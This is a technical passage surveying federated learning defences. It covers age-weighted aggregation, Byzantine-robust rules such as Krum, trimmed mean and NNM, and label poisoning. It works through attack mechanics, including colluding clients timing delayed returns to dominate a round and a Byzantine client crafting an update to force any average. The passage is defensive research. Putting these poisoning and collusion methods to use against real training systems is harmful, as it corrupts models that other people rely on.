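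*FedStaleWeight* proves that clients benefit from being faster under rescaling if the pool of clients is large enough. When all clients are equally fast, the pool only needs more clients than the buffer has places. The algorithm printed in the paper differs slightly from the derivation. It leaves out the factor $b$ and weights updates by $\mathbb{E}[\tau_i] + 1$, which gives faster clients a small advantage before rescaling.

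### What the game leaves out

The paper assumes in its game that clients take part continuously and lose nothing by slowing down. It notes that slowing down could even save power, which would give otherwise indifferent clients a reason to do it. The convergence proof assumes that every client is equally likely to appear in a buffer, although the method is meant to solve the problem of unequal appearance. The paper suggests that a server could enforce equal chances by using each client at most once per update.

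Clients in the game can choose their speed but cannot lie about staleness. In the published algorithm, however, each client reports the version number of its starting model along with its update. A fast client could always report an old version, so that each of its frequent updates received the weight of a slow client's update. With the numbers above, this would multiply its influence by 6.7 before rescaling. The server can prevent this by keeping its own record of which version it sent to each client.

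No client in the experiment slowed down on purpose, so it tested accuracy but not incentives. The slow clients held all the examples of four classes, and the fast clients held all the examples of the other six. On CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the method reached higher accuracy sooner than plain averaging with a buffer. The paper shows this only as example curves, without a table of results.

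This is close to the best case for favouring slow clients, because no other client had data from the missing classes. Hu, Chen and Larsson favoured fresh updates after testing devices whose speed was unrelated to their data. The two results are compatible if the benefit of giving slow clients extra weight depends on how much their data differ from everyone else's.

### When holding back pays

The same reasoning gives a simple test for any weight that is a power of age. This calculation does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a client contributes once every $m$ rounds, and the server weights its update by $\text{age}^q$. The client's age is $m$ each time it contributes, so its weight is $m^q$. Averaged over the $m$ rounds, its influence before rescaling is

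$$\frac{m^q}{m} = m^{q-1}.$$

When $q$ is below 1, a client gains influence by contributing more often. At $q = 1$ its frequency makes no difference, and above 1 it gains influence by contributing less often. The table compares clients that contribute every round, every fifth round and every tenth round.

| Weight of an update | $q$ | Every round | Every 5th round | Every 10th round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
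| Discount in *Papaya* | −1/2 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equal weights | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Age | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age squared, as in the AWU experiment | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

The row for *Papaya* applies to clients that train without a break, so a client's age and the staleness of its update rise together. Discounting stale updates further reduces the influence of slow clients, which already send fewer updates.

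The rule of Hu and colleagues is exponential in age rather than a power of it, but the same approach works. With $\gamma = 1.17$, a device that contributes at every interval has more influence than one that contributes once every 2 to 20 intervals. Beyond 20 intervals, longer waits give a device more and more influence, because the weight grows exponentially with age. Honest devices in their simulation never waited nearly that long, but a dishonest one could.

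An exponent of 1, which makes weight proportional to age, would remove the reward for slowing down on purpose, but also much of the protection that age weighting gave against fast, biased clients. In the AWU experiment with 30% biased clients, it would have raised their weight from 10% to about 30%, roughly the level at which accuracy collapsed under plain averaging.

### Five clients that arrive together

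The settings of the AWU experiment show how much a small group could gain by holding back. Of the 100 clients, 95 are ordinary and respond in 39% of rounds, with an average weight of about 10 when they do. Together they bring a total weight of about 372 to a typical round. The other five clients agree to respond only in every tenth round. Each then has an age of 10 and a weight of $10^2 = 100$, so the group brings 500. Its share of that round is

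$$\frac{500}{500 + 372} \approx 57\%.$$

Four clients would be enough for a majority.

Two features of the rule limit what the group gains over a longer period. The first is rescaling, which keeps the group's share of any round from exceeding 100%. Without rescaling, a client that contributes in every tenth round would have ten times the influence of one that contributes in every round. The group also has no weight in the nine rounds between its contributions, so its long-run share is about 5.7%, or 4.3 times what it would get by responding every round.

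The second is the cap on age. With the cap, a group that waits 20 rounds still gets 57% of the total weight in one round, but only half as often. Without it, five clients that waited 100 rounds would each have a weight of 10,000, and together they would have 99% of the total weight in the round when they returned.

The five clients produce the largest single burst of influence by arriving together, but they gain more over time by staggering their returns. If each returns every tenth round, and no two return in the same round, rescaling reduces their influence less.

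| Behaviour of the five clients | Share of weight when any of them respond | Long-run share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respond in every round | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Return together in every tenth round | 57% | 5.7% |
| Return in every tenth round, at different times | 21% | 10.6% |

Clients that make up 5% of the total therefore get more than 10% of the long-run influence when they stagger their returns. This is slightly less than the 12% they would have under plain averaging if they responded in every round. Age weighting still reduces their long-run influence, but by much less than one would expect from the 1.3% figure, and it gives them a new ability to dominate a round of their choice.

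The harm a burst does depends on when it comes. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports that poisoned clients have the most effect in late rounds, and that a model may recover substantially within a few rounds if enough of these clients stop taking part. The effect of a burst in the middle of training might therefore fade before the group returns, while a burst in the last round would go straight into the finished model. To time a burst for the last round, the group would have to know when training was due to end.

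A server that records which clients participate in each round might detect such a group. In the AWU simulation, only about 1% of an ordinary client's returns follow an absence of ten rounds or more. Five such returns in the same round would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 rounds. In a real network they would be less suspicious, because many phones may go offline and come back at the same times.

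### Evidence on deliberate timing, and a rule that ignores waiting

No published experiment appears to have tested clients that delay their updates to gain weight from age. The closest work concerns attackers that wait for rounds with few honest clients. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) analyses this strategy and cites an earlier attack, SNOOP, that uses it. Under age weighting, such an attacker could also benefit from the wait itself, since its weight would grow.

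Maric and Abbas recommend capping the weight of any client whose participation rate differs greatly from a typical honest client's. Such a cap could stop a group of clients from slowing down on purpose, but it would also apply to the clients that age weighting is meant to help, those with slow hardware. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, which describes deliberate delay as a form of attack, calls the balance between including slow clients and resisting malicious ones a key design challenge.

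Another option is to reduce the influence of fast clients without rewarding slow ones. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, do this with an algorithm called Throttle. A client's first update in a round has a weight of $1/n$, whenever it arrives. Later updates from the same client in the same round have weights of $1/q$, $1/q^2$ and so on, where $q$ is now a constant that the server chooses. A new round starts once every client has reported. However many updates a client sends, its total weight in a round stays below

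$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q-1}.$$

With 100 clients and $q = 11$, a client that reports once has a weight of 0.01, and one that floods the server with updates has at most 0.11. A client can still gain weight by reporting faster, but only up to that limit, and it gains none by waiting. In the reported experiments, Throttle was faster and more robust to attacks than the existing methods tested. It also did better than standard asynchronous training when there were no attackers.

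The theory behind Throttle assumes that all clients draw from the same data, so it does not show how well the method works for slow clients with unusual data. Throttle also gives clients a different reason to hold back, which is that a single silent client can nearly stop training. A round ends only when every client has reported, so that client can keep the round open indefinitely while the other clients' repeated updates shrink towards zero.

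## One arbitrary client against any weighted average

Rules that weight updates by age or attendance control how much each client's update counts, but not what the client sends, so a Byzantine client, which can send any update, can exploit them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a server cannot tolerate even one such client if it combines updates in a weighted sum.

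### The theorem and its proof

Let client $i$ send the vector $V_i$, and let the server compute

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i V_i,$$

where no weight $\lambda_i$ is zero. Suppose that client $n$ is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector $U$. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\right).$$

When the server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other terms, the honest updates cancel and $F = U$.

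For example, if three clients have equal weights and the two honest ones send 2 and 4, the third can make the average −10 by sending $3 \times (-10) - 2 - 4 = -36$. The average is then $(2 + 4 - 36)/3 = -10$.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others send. Without that knowledge, the attacker controls the average less precisely but can still do great harm. For example, if the third client guessed that the others would send 0, it would send −30, and the average would be −8.

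### Why a small weight does not help

The age-weighted update gives clients different weights in different rounds, but the weights do not depend on what the updates contain. Each round's result is therefore a weighted sum of the clients' updates, so the theorem applies. It also applies to FedAU and to discounts for stale updates.

Suppose the honest clients in the example have ages of 3 and 4 and the Byzantine client has an age of 1. With squared ages, their weights are 9, 16 and 1. The Byzantine client now has 4% of the total weight instead of a third, so it has to send

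$$26 \times (-10) - 9 \times 2 - 16 \times 4 = -342.$$

The result is again −10. A client with a smaller weight just has to send a larger vector, which takes no extra effort. In the AWU experiment with 30 fast clients, each fast client had about 0.3% of the weight in a typical round, compared with 1.7% under plain averaging. A Byzantine client in the place of one of them could have made up the difference by sending an update about five times as large.

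Blanchard and colleagues note that the server could set the attacker's weight to zero, but it would first have to know which client was the attacker. Under AWU, the server could not set that weight to zero even if it knew, because the weights are always positive.

AWU's results with copied zeros are consistent with the theorem, because those clients ran the normal training code. But the theorem rules out the same protection against adversarial clients that can send any update.

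### Clipping

The obvious reply is to limit the size of each update. Clipping shortens any vector longer than a threshold $\tau$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\text{Clip}_\tau(x) = \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x \rVert}\right) x.$$

Clipping with $\tau = 5$ would change −342 to −5. The age-weighted average would then be 2.96, close to the 3.28 that the honest clients would have produced alone. With equal weights, the average would be 0.33, compared with 3 for the honest clients alone. Clipping therefore allows a small weight to limit a client's influence, since the client can no longer offset that weight with a huge vector.

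The threshold is hard to choose because setting it too high leaves attackers room to do damage, while setting it too low cuts honest updates and hurts training. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) starts from the median size of the updates in each round. A malicious update clipped to the median could still outweigh smaller honest ones, so the method clips oversized updates to the smallest size in the round instead. One client could then weaken many other clients' updates by sending a tiny one.

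Clipping also leaves an attacker free to choose the direction of its update. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) studies backdoors, which make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client in 20 defeated clipping at every threshold that left the model usable.

Clipped updates from many attackers can still add up. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) therefore clips the combined update, in case malicious clients form a majority in a round. This limits how far one bad round can move the model, but it doesn't limit the number of bad rounds.

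### Median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum

The theorem does not apply to robust aggregators, because they make each update's influence depend on the other updates. Suppose five honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, which average 4, and two Byzantine clients both send 100. The plain average of all seven is 31.4.

The **coordinate-wise median** takes the middle value separately for each model parameter. Here it is 5, and it would still be 5 if the attackers sent values of one million.

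The **trimmed mean** also treats each parameter separately. It drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients it is meant to tolerate, and averages the rest. With $f = 2$, it keeps 3, 5 and 9 and returns 5.67.

The **geometric median** is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. In one dimension this is the ordinary median, 5. Moving from 5 to 6 would bring the point closer to three clients and take it further from four. With more parameters, the geometric median can differ from the median of each parameter taken separately, because it treats each update as a whole. It has no simple formula, so a method described in *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, approximates it with the Weiszfeld algorithm. This algorithm repeatedly averages the updates, giving less weight to those further from its current estimate.

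**Krum**, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced with their theorem, selects one client's update. It scores each update by its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

and picks the update with the lowest score. With seven clients and $f = 2$, each has three neighbours:

| Value sent | Squared distances to the three nearest others | Score |
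| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 4, 16 | 21 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 1, 4, 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 4, 9, 16 | 29 |
| 9 | 16, 36, 49 | 101 |
| 100 (both) | 0, 8,281, 9,025 | 17,306 |

Krum returns 3. It scores each value using only its nearest neighbours, because two attackers working together can defeat a score based on all distances. If one sent 100 and the other sent 20, then 20 would be the average of all seven values. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the values, so a server using all distances would pick 20. Krum gives 20 a score of 635 and still picks 3.

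Krum requires $n \ge 2f + 3$. Every score then includes at least one honest neighbour, so an attacker cannot get a low score just by staying close to its accomplices. Seven clients can include at most two attackers, and 100 can include at most 48.

Under this condition, Blanchard and colleagues proved that the update Krum chooses points, on average, in roughly the right direction. The proof also requires honest clients to draw from the same data and their gradients to have little noise. With seven clients, two of them attackers, the true gradient must be more than seven times as long as the typical noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, but this requirement becomes harder to meet near the end of training, when gradients shrink.

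### Unusual honest clients

If four clients send 2 and a fifth sends 12, the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all return 2. The fifth client then has no influence on the result, even if its data are genuine. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) states that Byzantine clients "cannot be distinguished from honest clients with outlying losses".

The damage can be worse when every client is unusual. Suppose three honest clients each hold a different class and send (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Their average is (1, 1, 1), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. Krum returns one client's vector and ignores the other two. The geometric median also gives (1, 1, 1), but only because the three vectors are arranged symmetrically.

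*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that most defences assumed clients had identically distributed data, and presents attacks that exploit skew in the data to defeat those defences. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that honest updates may be scattered while carefully made malicious ones form a dense cluster, which a server may mistake for the honest group.

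Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a way to measure how far such a rule can miss. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every set $S$ of $n - f$ updates that could be the honest ones,

$$\lVert F - \bar x_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar x_S \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the set. This is the $\kappa$ that Ruan and colleagues use in their error bounds.

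For the trimmed mean, the proven bound on $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero as the fraction of attackers falls. For the median, geometric median and Krum, the bound stays above a positive constant, because these rules can differ from the average of the honest updates even without an attack. For example, the median of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 is 3, while the average is 4.

### How many attackers a server can tolerate

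With identical data, the usual limit is just under half of all clients. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that skew can lower it. They describe skew with two numbers, $G$ and $B$, such that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_H \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla L_H \rVert^2.$$

$H$ is the set of honest clients, $\nabla L_i$ is client $i$'s gradient and $\nabla L_H$ is the honest average. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, and $B$ limits how fast disagreement grows with the average gradient. If all that the server knows about the data is that they satisfy this condition, no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

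$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

The limit is 50% for $B = 0$, 33% for $B = 1$ and 17% for $B = 2$. Below the limit, an error at least proportional to $G^2 f/(n - (2 + B^2)f)$ is still unavoidable, and it grows rapidly near the limit.

The proof uses two cases in which the server receives the same messages. Suppose that, of ten clients, three have data that fit the value 12 and three have data that fit 0. The other four also fit 0 best, but their losses are nearly flat, so they provide little evidence either way. The honest clients' best value is near 12 if the three clients at 0 are Byzantine, and 0 if the three at 12 are. The server cannot tell which case it is in, so any model it chooses is far from correct in at least one of them. $B$ restricts how flat the four losses can be. When $f/n$ is at or above its limit, they can be as flat as the attacker needs, and the two answers can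 be arbitrarily far apart.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues found a similar drop in tolerance on MNIST. They used ten honest workers, each with images of a single digit, and added one to nine Byzantine workers. They tested the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum, each with an extra mixing step meant to help with skewed data. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

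Fast Byzantine clients would quickly reach the limit of this tolerance, because a robust rule applied each round uses only the updates that arrive in that round. In the AWU experiment, 15 fast clients out of 100 supplied more than a quarter of the updates in a typical round.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed bucketing as a way to deal with skew. The server divides the updates into random groups, averages each group and passes the averages to a robust rule. Averaging brings the updates of honest clients with different data closer together.

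However, one attacker can contaminate a whole group. If four of 16 clients are Byzantine and each group has two members, they could contaminate four of the eight groups. A rule that withstands bad inputs from just under half of the groups would then withstand just under a quarter of clients being Byzantine in the worst case. *Hammer and Anvil* tested a related defence, median of means, which also divides updates into random groups. The defence resisted one malicious client among 20 but failed against two.

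Allouah, Gupta and colleagues proposed nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), which replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including itself. In the earlier example with seven clients, the five updates nearest to any honest value are the five honest ones, so each honest value becomes their average, 4. The two values of 100 become 43.4, the average of 100, 100, 9, 5 and 3. After this mixing, the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum all return exactly 4.

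They compared the two methods on MNIST with very skewed data and four Byzantine workers out of 17. Without attackers, ordinary training reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy under whichever of five attacks harmed it most.

| Robust rule | Alone | With bucketing | With NNM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
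| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

NNM gave all four rules their highest worst-case accuracy, but the strongest attack still lowered accuracy by at least 19 points. These figures use the highest accuracy reached during training, so the final models may have been less accurate.

The theory promises less than the experiment shows. NNM turns a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ into one with a coefficient of at most

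$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

This guarantees an improvement only if fewer than about 11% of clients are Byzantine, even when the starting rule is very weak. In the experiment, 24% of clients were Byzantine. NNM also compares every pair of updates, and when the data are very skewed, an honest client's nearest neighbours may include attackers.

### The MultiKrum proof

Krum discards all but one update, which wastes most of the honest clients' work. MultiKrum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 5$, it would average all five honest values in the earlier example and return 4. Blanchard and colleagues proposed MultiKrum as an extension of Krum. Many practitioners came to prefer it, but for years it had no proof of robustness.

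Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one. They define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest robustness coefficient that holds for a rule in every case, and prove that for MultiKrum

$$\kappa^* \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt{2}+1)^2,\ \left(\frac{\sqrt{n-2f}+\sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{f}{m}\right)^2\right\}.$$

They also prove lower bounds. For 100 clients, ten of them Byzantine, the formulas give:

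| Rule | Lower bound on $\kappa^*$ | Upper bound on $\kappa^*$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any rule | 0.125 | none |
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, $m = 90$ | 0.50 | 2.62 |

MultiKrum's upper bound is never larger than Krum's, and here it is less than half as large. But the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is better in this case.

The lower bound for MultiKrum comes from an example in which it removes the wrong clients. Suppose six honest clients send 0, two honest clients send −1 and two attackers send 0.99. The honest average is −0.25. With $m = 8$, MultiKrum keeps the attackers, because they are slightly closer to the majority, and drops the two honest clients at −1. It returns about 0.25. The plain average of all ten values is almost 0, which is closer to the honest average.

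### Rules and attacks from 2026

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed with worker momentum, limits how far an outlier can shift the result but still includes the outlier. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that including outliers in this way leaves an error that grows with data skew and the fraction of attackers.

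Suppose four honest clients send −1, four send 1 and two attackers send 1,000. The honest average is 0. With the clipping distance that the theory prescribes, the server at first counts each attacker's value as 2. Even if the server's estimate starts at the correct answer, it moves to 0.4 after one step and settles at about 0.58.

Their rule, TQ (truncated quadratic), ignores any update beyond the threshold instead of shortening it. In this example it stays at 0. The server estimates the threshold from medians, and the rule still works if the server assumes almost half the clients are Byzantine.

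TQ was tested on partly skewed data against six attacks. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks, in per cent. It includes centred clipping in an equivalent form called Huber aggregation.

| Rule | MNIST, 7 of 20 Byzantine | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 Byzantine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric median | 9.5 | 53.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 31.7 | 46.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 57.8 | 51.2 |
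| Krum | 65.0 | 39.9 |
| Huber aggregation | 9.8 | 42.2 |
| TQ | 91.5 | 68.2 |

The choice of attacks suits TQ. Wang, Sheng and colleagues enlarged one of them so that its vectors would be longer than honest ones, and TQ easily discards long vectors. Against two subtler attacks on MNIST, Huber aggregation scored two to three points higher than TQ. TQ also ignores an honest client whose update lies beyond the threshold, so it does not solve the problem of legitimate minorities.

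Their tests also confirm the weaknesses of mixing. On MNIST, the other rules tolerated at least six attackers among 20 without bucketing, but failed with more than four with bucketing. NNM helped when the data were moderately skewed, but the rules that used it failed when the data were very skewed and 30% of the clients were attackers.

Other recent methods give the server extra information. EnCAgg requires the server to know at least two honest clients. It groups similar updates, uses the known clients to identify the honest group, and then tries to recover honest outliers near the edge of that group. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small trusted dataset on the server.

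Attacks have also become easier to carry out. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, tested attackers that neither communicate with one another nor know which defence the server uses. With 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 81 | 77 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12 | 26 |
| Trimmed mean | 15 | 51 |
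| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 22 |

Honest clients in these tests drew their data from the same distribution, so the losses cannot be due to skewed data. The robust rules did much better than plain averaging, but none kept accuracy close to its normal level. For servers without trusted data, Mouri and colleagues recommend MultiKrum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

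## Poisoned labels: when the plain mean does better than robust rules

Blanchard and colleagues' theorem against weighted averages assumes a client that can send any vector. Many realistic attackers can do less. For example, spammers with accounts on an organisation's email system can mark spam as legitimate mail, but the system's own software still computes their updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) study this weaker threat, known as label poisoning, in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, where any fraction of a poisoned client's labels can be wrong. They proved that the plain mean can then have a better guarantee than robust rules if honest clients' data differ enough.

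### Why a wrong label has a limited effect

Softmax regression, a simple classifier, shows where the limit comes from. The model computes a score for each class from an example's features (the pixel values of an image, say) and turns the scores into probabilities. For an example with features $a$ and label $b$, the gradient for the parameters of class $k$ is

$$\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{b=k\}\big)\,a,$$

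where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The label affects only the multiplier in brackets, which always lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose there are three classes, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct. The multipliers are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the gradient is 0.37 times as long as $a$. If an attacker changes the label to the third class, the multipliers become 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the gradient is 1.16 times as long as $a$. It can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as long, even if the model is certain of the right answer and the label is wrong. Relabelling therefore can't produce the kind of huge vector that a Byzantine client can send to make up for a small weight.

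The limit holds only if the attacker does not change the features. Multiplying every pixel value by 1,000 could make the gradient 1,000 times longer. Training software that rescales all images to a fixed range would restore the limit, as long as the attacker cannot change the software. Peng and colleagues have no proof of the limit for neural networks, but they measured the poisoned gradients in two small networks they trained, and the gradients stayed bounded throughout.

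### Measuring skew and attack strength

Peng and colleagues compare two distances. The first, $\xi$, measures how much honest clients' data differ. It is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average. The second, $A$, measures the strength of the attack, and is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and the same honest average:

$$\xi = \max_{\text{honest } k}\lVert \nabla f_k - \nabla f\rVert, \qquad A = \max_{\text{poisoned } k}\lVert \nabla \tilde f_k - \nabla f\rVert.$$

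Here $f$ is the honest clients' average loss, and $\tilde f_k$ is a client's loss on its poisoned data. Both limits must hold for every possible model.

$\xi$ is small when honest clients' data are similar, which makes a poisoned client stand out, but it is large when each honest client holds a different class. For softmax regression with nine such clients and ten classes, the paper's bounds imply that $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$, if the poisoned clients' features are similar in size to everyone else's. In the experiments with one digit per client, $A$ and $\xi$ were nearly equal.

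### The guarantees

If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is poisoned, the plain mean differs from the honest average by $\delta$ times the gap between the poisoned and honest averages, so its error is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule's error is at most $\rho\,\xi$, where a larger $\rho$ means a weaker rule. For every rule, $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1.

The conference version of the paper, by Peng, Li and Ling, turns these distances into bounds on training. If clients compute gradients on all their data and the server takes $T$ steps of size $\gamma$, the best model found satisfies

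$$\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 \le \frac{8\,(f(x_0)-f^*)}{\gamma T} + \begin{cases}10\,\delta^2A^2 & \text{for the mean,}\\ 10\,\rho^2\xi^2 & \text{for a robust rule.}\end{cases}$$

The first term, which depends on the starting model $x_0$ and the lowest possible loss $f^*$, vanishes with more training, but the second remains. The longer version reaches the same conclusion for clients that send momentum computed from one random example at a time.

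Because the constants are equal, the mean has the better guarantee whenever $\delta A$ is less than $\rho\,\xi$. The table shows when this holds even for a robust rule with the smallest possible $\rho$.

| Poisoned clients | $\delta$ | Smallest possible $\rho$ | Mean has the better guarantee if $A/\xi$ is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

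Actual rules have weaker guarantees. The proven error bound for the trimmed mean grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches one half. For FABA, a rule that repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average, this happens as $\delta$ approaches one third. The bound for centred clipping is proportional to $\delta$ instead of $\delta^2$.

A small example shows how a robust rule can do worse than the mean. Nine honest clients each hold a different digit, and the model has one parameter per digit. Each honest client sends 9 for its own digit and 0 for the others, so the average of their updates is 1 for every parameter. A tenth client with poisoned labels sends 9 for the first digit and 0 for the rest.

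| | First parameter | Each of the other eight | Distance from honest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest average | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain mean | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 1.125 | 0 | 2.83 |

For eight of the nine digits, the largest value comes from the only honest client that has examples of that digit, and the trimmed mean discards it. The trimmed mean still trains only the parameter that the poisoned client pushed. In this example $A$ equals $\xi$, and the mean's error is exactly $\delta A$.

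### What "order-optimal" means

Peng and colleagues also proved that some error is unavoidable for any algorithm that cannot tell from clients' identities which ones are poisoned. Suppose that nine clients have examples labelled 1 and a tenth has examples labelled 2. The tenth client may be poisoned. It may also be an honest client with unusual data, in which case one of the other nine is poisoned. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, although the correct models differ. The squared gradient must therefore be at least of order

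$$\delta^2\min\{A^2,\xi^2\}$$

in one of them.

When $A$ is at most a constant multiple of $\xi$, the mean's error has the same order as this minimum. The mean is then order-optimal, meaning no other rule can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor. That constant could still matter in practice. With full gradients and $A \le \xi$, the proofs give an upper bound of $10\,\delta^2A^2$ and a lower bound of $\delta^2A^2/4$, a factor of 40 apart.

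The mean's guarantee covers any fraction of poisoned clients, even a majority, but it does not ensure an accurate model. With 80% poisoned, the mean can be off by $0.8A$, and the model mostly learns the wrong labels. The theorem shows only that other rules have the same problem in the worst case.

### One poisoned client in ten

The main experiments had ten clients, one of them poisoned. Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They divided the data among the clients at random, with moderate skew, or with one class per client. In one attack, the poisoned client changed each label $b$ to $9-b$, so that a 2 became a 7. In the other, it used the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability.

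With randomly divided data, most rules came close to the accuracy of training without an attack, though the mean was clearly worse than the robust rules in softmax regression. With moderate skew, FABA and LFighter were the best rules for softmax regression. LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, sorts the clients' gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser one. With one class per client, the mean was the most accurate rule in all three models, and the trimmed mean failed in both neural networks.

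Every rule fell short of attack-free accuracy in that last split. One reason is that the ten classes were divided among ten clients, so the poisoned client held the only examples of its class, and no way of combining updates could supply their correct labels.

Another test on MNIST varied the skew and the share of the poisoned client's labels that were wrong. Smaller values of the parameter $\beta$ mean more skew. The table gives the accuracy in per cent of the mean, followed by that of the best of four robust rules (trimmed mean, FABA, centred clipping and LFighter).

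| $\beta$ | No labels flipped | 60% flipped | All flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 94.4 / 94.3 | 94.3 / 94.4 | 94.2 / 94.4 |
| 1 | 94.4 / 94.0 | 93.9 / 94.2 | 94.2 / 94.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.1 / 94.0 | 93.7 / 93.8 | 83.3 / 94.5 |
| 0.05 | 94.7 / 93.2 | 94.2 / 93.4 | 85.7 / 93.8 |
| 0.03 | 94.3 / 93.0 | 93.7 / 92.1 | 83.1 / 94.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.6 / 91.6 | 93.6 / 90.4 | 85.1 / 82.8 |

The mean was best in 21 of the full test's 36 combinations of skew and flipping, but six of those 21 had no flipped labels. Among the 30 combinations with an attack, it was best in 15. The comparison puts the mean at a disadvantage, because a real server would have to choose its robust rule in advance.

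Robust rules most clearly outperform the mean when all the labels are wrong and the skew is strong but not extreme. For $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, LFighter reached about 94%, which was 8 to 11 points more than the mean. One likely reason is that other clients still held correctly labelled examples of the poisoned client's digits, so discarding that client did little harm.

Such a rule can also reduce accuracy when there are no poisoned gradients to remove. At $\beta = 0.03$, LFighter's accuracy was 85.2% with no labels flipped and 94.0% with all of them flipped. It apparently discarded useful honest gradients when there was no attack, and the poisoned ones when there was.

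The mean's advantage at the strongest skew has a similar explanation. At $\beta = 0.01$, it beat FABA by 7.8 points without any flipped labels and by 7.7 points with all of them flipped. Its lead over each of the other three rules was smaller under the full attack than without one. The mean does well here mainly because it keeps rare honest data that the other rules throw away, not because it resists poison especially well. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) describes the same difficulty for defences that look for anomalies, since honest updates can also point far from the average when data is skewed.

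Peng and colleagues repeated the neural-network experiments with two and three poisoned clients out of ten. Accuracy fell for every rule as more clients were poisoned, but with one class per client the mean generally stayed the most accurate. The bound predicts a steep decline, since going from one poisoned client to three multiplies $\delta^2$ by nine.

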